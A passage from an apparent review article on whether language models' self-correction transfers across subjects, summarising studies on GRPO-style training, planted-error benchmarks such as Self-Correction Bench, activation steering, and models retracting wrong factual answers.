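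advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every word in an attempt gets the same score, so training penalizes a wrong attempt's sound opening steps as much as its error. ROSD aims to avoid this uniform scoring, and it succeeded on the subjects it trained on, where Qwen3-4B averaged 72.8% after ROSD, 69.9% after GRPO and 67.0% after SDPO.

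The order changed on subjects outside the two Qwen models' training. Each model was tested on the four datasets it had not trained on and on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. GRPO scored higher than ROSD, and ROSD higher than SDPO, in all ten averages. For example, Qwen3-8B trained on chemistry averaged 53.1% with GRPO, 45.7% with ROSD and 18.3% with SDPO.

SDPO is a weak baseline here, though Zhao and colleagues stress the advantage over it. After training on tool use, Qwen3-4B with SDPO scored about 1% or less on each of the four science tests. Those questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model had presumably stopped giving answers in a readable form.

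The untrained model is a better baseline, and the paper's main results include its science and tool-use scores. Compared with that baseline, ROSD made the model worse in 25 of 40 comparisons and GRPO did so in 15. Training Qwen3-4B on chemistry with ROSD lowered its materials science score from 62.9% to 34.6%. The test sets are small (50 questions in biology, 80 in physics) and the cross-subject scores average the last three evaluations, so a difference of a point or two means little, unlike the 28-point fall. On this evidence, pinpointing the error during training did not give the models a skill they could use in neighbouring sciences.

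One of the training examples suggests a reason. A biology question gives a protein sequence with four mutations and asks for its "fitness", with the options 0.0, 0.008, 0.691 and 1.002. The model noted that the question provides no data for calculating an answer, then chose 0.0 because mutations usually do harm. After being shown the correct answer, 0.008, it wrote the diagnosis that four mutations can leave a little function intact. That is true, but nothing in the question separates 0.0 from 0.008. No check would have caught this error, so the repair contains no checking method that could carry over to physics.

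### From mathematics to general knowledge, planning and medicine

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, report a much larger improvement outside the training subject, which they got by training on solutions that most researchers discard. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the reference. They then fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on about 3,600 matching solutions and another copy on about 3,600 that did not match. The second set contained no corrections or labels marking the errors. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

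| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics | General knowledge and reasoning | Planning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 44.5% | 28.8% | 57.3% |
| Solutions with matching answers | 53.5% | 51.4% | 33.4% | 68.6% |
| Solutions with non-matching answers | 53.5% | 66.2% | 39.0% | 71.8% |

The general column averages MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover school and professional subjects, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Across the five models, training on the non-matching solutions rather than the matching ones gave scores that were an average of 12.0 points higher on these general tests and 4.1 points higher on planning and medicine. Tian and colleagues also trained the models on MMLU questions and tested them on mathematics. The average advantage was only 2.0 points, and the two largest models did slightly better with the matching solutions.

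The models trained on non-matching solutions wrote "wait", "but" and "maybe" more often. Tian and colleagues show one of them solving a single mathematics problem, about dog walkers. It reached 3, wrote that this was wrong, reconsidered and finished with the right answer, 5. The model trained on matching solutions gave 0, which the problem had explicitly ruled out. Tian and colleagues report only final accuracy and did not count how often the models corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones in any subject, so their results do not show whether seeing more mistakes in training makes a model better at catching its own.

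Their own data also make the mistake-catching explanation doubtful. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify what had gone wrong in each non-matching solution. It classified 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions (about 71%) as marking errors, where either the reference answer was wrong or the program had misread a correct answer. If those labels are right, most of the "failed" solutions were probably correct. The two training sets then differ less in correctness than their names suggest, and they may differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problems or the form of the answers.

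The MMLU solutions offer a rough test, because Gemini blamed the marking for only 23% of them. If learning from real mistakes were the cause, the non-matching MMLU solutions should have helped more. On the same planning and medicine tests, they led by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the non-matching mathematics solutions. (MMLU questions include medicine, so both kinds of MMLU training may have left less room for improvement.)

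One of the genuinely wrong solutions shows what a model might learn from such text. The problem asks for a car's average speed over five hours and gives a graph of distance covered. The vertical axis is labelled every two squares, at 40, 80, 120 and 160 miles. The solution counts each square as 40 miles instead of 20, so it gets 320 miles and a speed of 64 miles per hour, twice the true figure. It then confirms the number of hours, rereads the last point on the graph, and adds up the distance hour by hour, but it repeats the same misreading of the axis throughout and ends by stating that the answer is correct. A model that imitates this is practising confirmatory reflection, in which reasoning after a first answer leaves that answer unchanged.

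Tian and colleagues' own explanation doesn't depend on correction. They trained for 20 passes through the data, and the models fitted the matching solutions faster. They argue that these solutions follow a few standard patterns, which the models overfit, while the others are more varied. They then designed a weighting scheme, GLOW, that gives more weight to any example the model is learning slowly:

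weight = α × (1 − σ(β × fall in loss since the previous pass))

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants. The weighting does not depend on whether a solution is correct. Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3% on the general tests after training on a weighted mixture of matching and non-matching solutions, compared with 65.6% for the same mixture without weighting. This result is consistent with variety preventing overfitting, an explanation that does not require the model to have become better at finding errors.

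Training on mathematics can also raise mathematics scores substantially while barely changing average scores on general benchmarks. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own solutions to mathematics problems, both correct and incorrect, with no rewards and no examples of correction. Single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 22.7% for the untrained model at its best setting to 39.5%. The average over five general benchmarks went from 34.9% to 35.0%, with small gains and losses on individual tests.

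Li and colleagues did not train for correction and report only final scores, so the flat result doesn't count against transfer of correction. It does show that a gain in mathematics implies little about other subjects. The same method also produced some transfer when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on science, logic and commonsense questions. On three tests that require combining facts from several passages, the model's average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, rose from 11.7 to 14.4. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 1.6 to 4.1 points. So a model can improve by a few points on unfamiliar tasks without training in correction. The 1.6% to 2% gain that Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues report is about the same size, and without repair counts there is no way to tell whether correction produced it.

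### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

SCoRe transferred to new programming problems and imitation did not, which raises the question of whether reinforcement learning generally transfers better between subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the same mathematics problems. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One copy learned from solutions with long reasoning, and the other from solutions written with thinking mode switched off. They trained a third copy with GRPO, which rewarded it only for correct final answers.

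| Test | Untrained | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, thinking mode off | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 32.3% | 53.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's scores in all four subjects outside mathematics. Both kinds of imitation made the model worse at programming and medicine. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0% for reinforcement learning on those four tests, but the individual scores average 51.0%, which is still higher than the better imitation model's 45.3%.

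The planning scores may exaggerate how much planning improved. All three methods raised them by more than 50 points from a very low start, so the untrained model may have been better at planning than it could show in the required format. The contrast is sharper without planning, as the other three subjects average 36.6% without training, 37.5% after imitation of long reasoning and 46.2% after reinforcement learning.

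Huan and colleagues also looked at more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found the same pattern: those trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities more reliably. They summarise transfer in an index:

transfer index = average relative gain in other subjects ÷ average relative gain in mathematics × 100

The raw scores are a better guide than the index, which divides by the gain in mathematics and so is inflated when that gain is small. The imitation model trained with thinking mode off gained so little in mathematics that its index is 741.5, against 79.6 for the reinforcement learning model, although it did worse on three of the four other subjects.

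Reinforcement learning may transfer better than imitation because, as Huan and colleagues found, it changes the model less. Word probabilities and internal states stayed closer to the original model's, and the words whose ranking moved most included logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Imitation shifted many words unrelated to the task. Although "But" can introduce a correction, Huan and colleagues did not measure whether answers improved after it.

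In their comparison, the imitation models learned from another model's writing, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own attempts, so the source of the text, rather than the rewards, could explain the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment the source was the same, since GRPO, ROSD and SDPO all train on the model's own attempts, and GRPO still did best in new subjects. They suggest that a reward for the final answer doesn't restrict how the model phrases its reasoning, while matching a teacher word by word ties it to the phrasing of one subject. Word-by-word training doesn't always do harm, though, since Li and colleagues' model imitated its own solutions and kept its general scores.

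The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on how the model was fine-tuned beforehand. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 0.6 points when it followed ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed solutions, and by 2.5 points when it followed fine-tuning with GLOW. The problems and rewards were the same in both cases.

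Reinforcement learning therefore transferred better in these comparisons, at least than training that matches a teacher or imitates another model. The gains that transferred were in accuracy, and they may not reflect better self-correction, because GRPO rewards a model equally for avoiding an error and for repairing one, and Huan and colleagues gave their models no separate chance to revise.

### Checks that could work in any subject

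There is still good reason to expect correction itself to transfer, because many checks that a model might learn in mathematics also apply to other subjects. Substituting a solution back into an equation, for example, tests the answer against the conditions of the question. A programmer does the same by running a function on an input with a known output. The equivalent check for a plan is to confirm that each action is possible at the point where it occurs. For a seating puzzle, it is to compare the finished order with every clue.

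Testing a few simple or extreme cases applies just as well to other subjects. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the problem is to count the different values of ⌊(−5/8)^x⌋, where x is zero or any larger number for which the power is real, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The model's first answer was that there are infinitely many, because the power keeps falling as x increases. Trying x = 1 and x = 2 would have exposed the mistake, because the power rises from −0.625 to about 0.39. The model's second answer correctly described the power as alternating in sign while shrinking towards zero, which leaves only the values 1, 0 and −1. The same kind of test would also catch a program that fails on an empty list, or a physics formula that gives a dropped object a speed above zero at the moment of release.

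Such a habit helps in a new subject only if the model can also recognise what the conditions are and evaluate them. Questions in code, planning and logic puzzles usually include their conditions, but medical questions often don't. To test a proposed treatment, the model has to recall which drugs are dangerous in combination, and if it has that wrong, it will confirm its own error. This kind of checking should therefore help most in subjects where the question contains what the model needs to test an answer. Huan and colleagues' scores fit this loosely, since reinforcement learning added 10.9 points in programming and 2.6 in medicine. However, those are gains in final accuracy, and many other differences between the tests could explain them.

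Tests of trained error detectors offer more direct evidence because they measure error-finding separately from problem-solving. Tyen and colleagues trained a classifier on their BIG-Bench Mistake collection, and some of its skill carried over to unfamiliar puzzles, though not enough to be useful. Unlike a self-correcting model, the classifier did not write the solutions it checked, so it need not share the misunderstandings that led to the errors. A model could learn to detect errors just as generally and still miss its own, as Qwen did in Sudoku after training on planted errors.

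Kumar and colleagues' two-attempt test could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train one copy of a model with SCoRe on mathematics and another by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, then have both answer questions in science, planning and medicine and review their answers. If SCoRe had taught a general skill, the first copy should correct a larger share of its wrong answers in those subjects than the second, without changing more of its right answers to wrong ones. The second copy's results would show how much improvement comes from better mathematics alone. The test needs only an answer key, which the benchmarks Huan and colleagues used already have.

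## Tests that plant an error in a finished model's answer

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise the error or because it has the ability but does not use it. In the first case it has to learn more of the subject, but in the second it might need only a general habit of checking, which it could learn in one subject and transfer to others. To tell these cases apart, researchers write a mistake into a finished model's answer, as if the model had made it, and let the model continue.

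### One error, two speakers

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, built *Self-Correction Bench* around pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already contains the words "The answer is 3." In the other, the user writes both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing who is speaking, and the two versions differ only in those markers. If a model corrects the user's 3 but leaves its own, a lack of arithmetic can't be the reason. Tsui measures the difference as follows:

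blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of conversations in which the model ends with the right answer. If a model's accuracy is 80% after a user's error and 28% after the same error in its own turn, the ratio is 0.35 and the blind spot is 65%. A model with accuracies of 8% and 2.8% would have the same blind spot, because the formula measures only the proportion of a model's ability to correct errors that goes unused.

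The benchmark has three datasets. One contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. Another contains 1,313 grade-school problems from GSM8K, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 added to each solution. The last contains 448 harder mathematics problems, with real mistakes by a language model other than the one being tested. In one of these problems, five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent sit around a circular table, with members of each party sitting together. The three groups can sit in 2 orders and the members of each five-person party in 120, which gives 28,800 seatings. The planted solution uses 60 orders per party instead of 120, which gives 7,200.

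Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. These are the models' average accuracies, including on a version in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
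| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Correction rates varied widely even on the trivial questions. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models in the study, answered 99.7% of these questions correctly when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when the same error was in its own.

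Part of the gap may come from whether the model has to reply, and have little to do with who made the error. When the error is in the model's own answer, "The answer is 3." looks like a complete reply, so the model can stop there. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to respond, and it can be marked correct by solving the problem afresh without examining the user's attempt. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of starting a new turn, and claims only that the conversational role matters.

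Tsui also tested four of the models outside mathematics, on logical deduction and on tracking shuffled objects, using faulty reasoning from Tyen and colleagues' collection. The average blind spot was 62.8%, close to the main result, but it was about 78% for object tracking and 48% for logic. Models therefore fail to use their ability to correct errors outside mathematics too, at least on step-by-step puzzles.

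### Switching the ability on

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on the grade-school problems to about 60%. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* reports a related effect, in which inserted expressions of uncertainty moved models away from wrong reasoning.

Every answer in Tsui's benchmark is wrong, though, so the experimenter adds "Wait" only where the model needs to correct itself. Early prompting methods got similar help from the answer key. About half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model could get those right just by switching its answer. To find out whether adding "Wait" helps in practice, researchers would also have to add it to right answers and count how many the model changes to wrong ones.

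Each Qwen3 model uses the same weights with thinking on or off, and the chat format selects the mode. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B recovered from an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own turn. With thinking off and "Wait" added, it recovered from 79.3%, and with thinking on, from 89.4%. Since the weights were the same, the low score can't mean that the model lacked the ability to correct the errors.

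Tsui also looked for the effect of conversational role inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Tsui recorded each model's internal state at the last word of an error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's turn, and averaged the difference over many problems. This average is a direction in the model's internal space that reflects whose turn contains the error. Subtracting it while the model processes an error in its own turn moves the state towards what it would be if the user had made the error. Changing a model's internal state as it runs is called steering.

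Steering at a moderate strength raised Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The steering direction was derived from the grade-school problems, but it also raised accuracy on the trivial questions from 13.6% to 48.6% and on the harder mathematics from 2.0% to 13.4%. This is decent evidence that the failure to correct errors has a shared cause across these problems. But all three datasets contain only mathematics or very simple questions, and Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems with steering was still well below the 65.2% it reached when the error came from a user. At a higher steering strength, its accuracy on the trivial questions fell back to 27.3%.

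"Wait" barely moved either model's internal state along this direction, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn during their original training that such words usually come before rechecking.

### Fine-tuning on correction traces

Tsui examined five collections of example responses for ordinary chat models, and the typical example in them had no hesitation markers. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example had 30 and 170. To test whether this difference causes the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that include errors and corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

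| Dataset | Error in user's message, before → after | Error in model's turn, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| Grade-school problems | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

On the first two datasets, the blind spot shrank partly because the model did worse after a user's error, which lowers the measure even if self-correction doesn't improve. If accuracy after a user's error had stayed at 65.2% on the grade-school problems, the blind spot there would have ended at 44% instead of 35%. But self-correction also improved substantially on those problems, with accuracy after an error in the model's own turn rising from 1.9% to 36.3%.

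Tsui tested the fine-tuned model only on the three main datasets, which are mathematical, and not on logic or object tracking. More than 98% of the training traces were about subjects other than mathematics, since Tsui had capped trace length and so removed most of the mathematical ones, which run longer. The result is therefore evidence of transfer from other subjects into mathematics, the reverse of the direction that matters most for models trained on mathematics and code. It supports the idea that models learn a general habit from correction traces, since Llama could hardly have learned much arithmetic from these.

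It may also explain why such light training was enough. Tsui used LoRA, the method that failed to teach Ye and colleagues' small models to benefit from corrections. Llama could already correct many of these errors when a user made them, so it may have needed only an internal prompt to correct them in its own answers. Tsui attributes much of the effect to the corrections in the traces, but adds that even the final solutions often work by ruling out wrong options, which is a kind of trial and correction.

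DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on about 600,000 reasoning traces, show a similar reduction of 84.1%. The 70-billion-parameter version also improved outside mathematics. With the error in its own turn, it solved 95.0% of the object-tracking problems, compared with 12.7% for the model it started from, and 69.4% of the logic problems, compared with 37.1%. DeepSeek's traces covered several subjects, so these scores do not show whether training on mathematics alone would have been enough.

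These tests used only planted errors. Wu and colleagues' models learned to correct them but still missed most of their own errors, and Tsui did not test whether fine-tuning helped Llama catch more of its own mistakes.

### Showing models their own mistakes

Tsui also tested three models that had no correction training on their own errors. The errors came from public collections of model output and were ones the models had left uncorrected. Tsui placed each mistake in a user's message, which had worked well for planted errors, but the models recovered from only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes.

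| Model | Kind of error | Number of errors | Right answer after seeing own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Mathematical | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematical | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematical | 274 | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematical (second collection) | 138 | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Factual | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 130 | 10.8% |

Qwen2.5 7B reached the right answer after 89.5% of planted user errors on grade-school problems and 57.6% on harder mathematics. Its lower score on its own mistakes is partly due to difficulty, because it made those mistakes on problems it found hard. But leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised that score only to 12.5%, on 64 errors.

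Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the models' unused ability to correct errors. The models had corrected none of these errors in their own answers, so they could have caught at least the ones they later caught in a user's message. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or for some other reason. Even the lower bound may be slightly too high, because a model that simply tried the problem again would get some answers right by luck, and the test doesn't control for this.

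Most of the planted errors that the model left uncorrected in its own turn were therefore ones it was able to correct. When the model had made the errors itself, changing the speaker led it to correct only about one in ten at best. Tsui warns against reading the 64.5% as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

### Interrupting a solution partway

A model may also correct an error more easily before it has finished its answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens (word pieces) of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then corrupted this opening, for instance by moving a decimal point or changing multiplication to division, and the original model finished the solution. These are the results for five of the models.

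| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

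On the competition problems of MATH-500, the two large ordinary models came fairly close to QwQ, a reasoning model. When all the models continued openings written by another model, these three were level on MATH-500, but QwQ fell to 24.0% on GSM8K, well below the other two. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ starts checking for errors only when the text so far resembles its usual style. R1 did much better than any ordinary model in every version of the test. So reasoning training seems to considerably strengthen an ability that large ordinary models already have.

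Llama 3.3 70B corrected a planted error in a problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The corrupted opening of the answer used 1.5 times, giving $15. The model then pointed out that the problem specified 1.2 and recalculated the rate as $12. Comparing the answer with the question is enough to catch this error. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may be artificially easy, and propose planting wrong steps to which the model assigns a high probability.

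How the error is planted also matters. Tsui's test and Silver and colleagues' test both planted errors in the model's own turn on GSM8K problems. Qwen 2.5 72B did better than Llama 3.3 70B in Tsui's test (58.0% against 27.5%), but the two were about equal in Silver and colleagues' test. A recovery rate therefore depends on the particular kind of planted error as well as the model, so comparing rates across studies means little.

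### Recent reasoning models

Reasoning models usually recover when researchers corrupt their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and at each point made one of seven changes, which included adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from there eight times, and counted as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

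Most models scored nearly perfectly on most changes, in science and logic as well as mathematics. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted the false claim that the difference is always 10. The model replied "Wait, no", restated the problem's condition and continued correctly.

Recovery seems to depend mainly on the ability of the model that continues after the change. When von Recum and colleagues switched models at that point, QwQ-32B recovered at least 97% of the time whichever of three models had written the opening, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered 65% to 68% of the time. They found that expressions of doubt became more common just after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" after an inserted wrong step raised robustness on the logic problems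 by less than one point, presumably because these models already stopped to check. Adding it raised robustness by 7 to 21 points when the change had led the model to an unrelated topic.

These high scores come from a favourable set of problems, because von Recum and colleagues kept only those that every model had solved. This isolates the effect of the inserted error, but it also excludes problems on which a model's own reasoning goes wrong. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses a less favourable design, inserting an unhelpful thought before the model has done any reasoning of its own. Von Recum and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind in which reasoning models struggled to recover.

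Recovery also looks less dependable in models that reason about images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gives such models misleading reasoning about a picture and reports that they occasionally correct themselves. One model first accepted that a boat was far from some potted plants, then noticed an inconsistency and decided that they were next to each other. In other cases, the models relied on general knowledge, such as that kites usually fly high, instead of checking the picture. Relying on general knowledge will sometimes correct an error, but it could also lead a model to reject a true description of an unusual scene.

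These tests cover few of the most capable commercial models, because most of their providers don't let users plant text in a model's own turn.

### Right answers with the error still standing

A model can recover from a planted error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an opening passage with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and compared the conclusion of the private reasoning with the final answer. In one case the reasoning ended at $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. Three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected the error like this on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and openly corrected it on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly more often than silently, on 42.7% of problems compared with 20.1%.

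The model might have ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again in the final answer. Phan and colleagues checked this by hiding the question, and separately by making the answer start with a reference to the earlier thinking. The silent recoveries persisted in both cases.

Results depend heavily on the scoring rule. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* counts silent bypass, in which the model reaches the right answer as though the error were not there, separately from self-correction. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) count only cases in which the model explicitly identifies the planted claim as wrong. They left a false claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In the comparison conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory.

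Models identified the error far more often when the false claim was repeated under a new label, such as a user's message. On puzzles about the order of five people or things, Llama 3.3 70B never identified the false claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 93.3% of the time when a user's message repeated it. At least one of the new labels produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the extra copy alone does not explain the increase. Reasoning models had less room to improve, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B already identified 76.7% of the errors without any relabelling.

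Final answers changed much less, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With only 30 problems per combination, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could often work out the right answer but did not treat a claim in their own reasoning as something to reject. Reaching the right answer without pointing out the false claim is not much help to a user who has already relied on it.

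### Errors that a model finds plausible

Tests with planted errors can show that a model has an ability it isn't using. They are poor evidence of how the model handles its own mistakes, because an inserted error like 3 + 4 = 6 is shallow in Li's terms and a strong model's own mistakes may not be.

Phan and colleagues' results on unmodified problems support this. They report that models silently recovered from naturally faulty reasoning on at most 1.9% of problems, but that is a share of all problems, including the many on which the reasoning was sound. When a model made its own reasoning error on a GSM8K problem, its final answer was right about 5% to 11% of the time. That is still far below the rates for planted errors, and similar to what Tsui found with different models.

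Phan and colleagues also used planted errors to find a direction inside each model that strengthens error-catching. Steering Qwen3-4B along this direction raised its accuracy on GSM8K after a planted error from 77% to nearly 90%. On unmodified problems the gains were mostly small, and the largest model rose from 94.3% to 95.0% on MATH-500. Phan and colleagues suggest that models fail on the hardest problems because they lack knowledge, which better checking cannot supply.

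Some evidence suggests that models still hold some information about their own mistakes. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would be right. Given one right and one wrong chain of reasoning, the probe ranked them correctly about 95% of the time, although the models' stated confidence was nearly the same for both (4.87 and 4.55 out of 5). The probe reached 79% at the first step, when many solutions cannot yet have gone wrong, so it may partly detect how hard the problem is for the model. Such a signal would mark an answer as doubtful without showing what to change, which might be why all four of the paper's attempts to use it for correction failed.

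## Retracting false facts: behaviour, probes and steering

A model can check a multiplication by redoing it, because the question supplies the numbers and the rules don't change. A false birthplace is harder to check. If a model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. The model has to look her up or rely on the same memory that produced the error. A model could therefore apply a habit of checking learned in mathematics to factual questions and still have nothing to check its answers against.

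### When memory can check itself

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a limit on what memory alone can do. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could infer from other knowledge. Without an outside source, a model's answer can't carry more information about the truth than the model acquired in training, however long it reasons. For a question with m equally likely answers, this sets a minimum error rate:

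error rate ≥ 1 − (information in the model + log 2) ÷ log m

Information here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing narrows down another. If the model never saw the birthday in training, the information is zero and m is 365, so it must be wrong at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since random guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. It doesn't limit accuracy on a sum, because the question itself determines the answer.

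The limit leaves room for correction when a model holds a fact but fails to produce it, which seems to be common in recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Models found reverse questions especially hard to answer, but when they could pick the answer from a list, they did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones.

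A model may be able to catch a factual error by answering an easier question about the same fact. For example, a model that names Hillary Clinton when asked for people born in New York can then recall where she was born and get Chicago.

### How often models take back a wrong answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, built a test from errors of this kind using two sets of questions. WIKIDATA asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, and CELEBRITY asks for a child of a named parent, which is harder for models than naming a celebrity's parent. Yang and Jia sampled answers from each model and then asked it separate verification questions, such as where the person was born. They kept wrong answers that the model's replies contradicted and right answers that its replies supported. They then put each answer back in the model's turn and let it continue,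 with no prompt to reconsider.

These are the model's own errors, and it can refute them, unlike most of the errors that Tsui presented to models as a user's. Whether the model "knows" better when it answers is less clear. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether a model gets the same question right in any of six attempts, and warns that a correct attempt doesn't show that the model knows the fact or recognises its error. Yang and Jia's filter is stricter, but it also relies on what the model writes in a separate conversation.

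They measured retraction in two ways:

recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

A model with low recall lets its errors stand, and one with low precision often takes back answers that were right.

| Model | WIKIDATA recall | WIKIDATA precision | CELEBRITY recall | CELEBRITY precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
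| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models rarely retracted, but their retractions were usually correct. Size helps, since Llama 3.1 70B reached 53.0% recall and 91.3% precision on its own set of WIKIDATA errors.

Even the small models can retract more than 26% of their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46.1% when the question began "Can you name", and 5.8% when it ended "Just name one." With the original wording, it stopped writing straight after the answer in 74% of cases, which left no room for a retraction. Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer so that the model had to continue. Recall on WIKIDATA rose to 57.4%, while precision fell to 82.5%. On CELEBRITY, recall stayed at about 14%. This is only a guess, but the extra word may have helped on WIKIDATA because it led the model to the relevant fact, but not on CELEBRITY,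 where it led elsewhere. A sentence that starts "Hillary Clinton is" will often continue with a profession or a birthplace, which the WIKIDATA questions are about, and seldom with her parents.

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which retract often but also reconsider answers needlessly. Their figures therefore describe ordinary chat models.

### What a probe reads after a false answer

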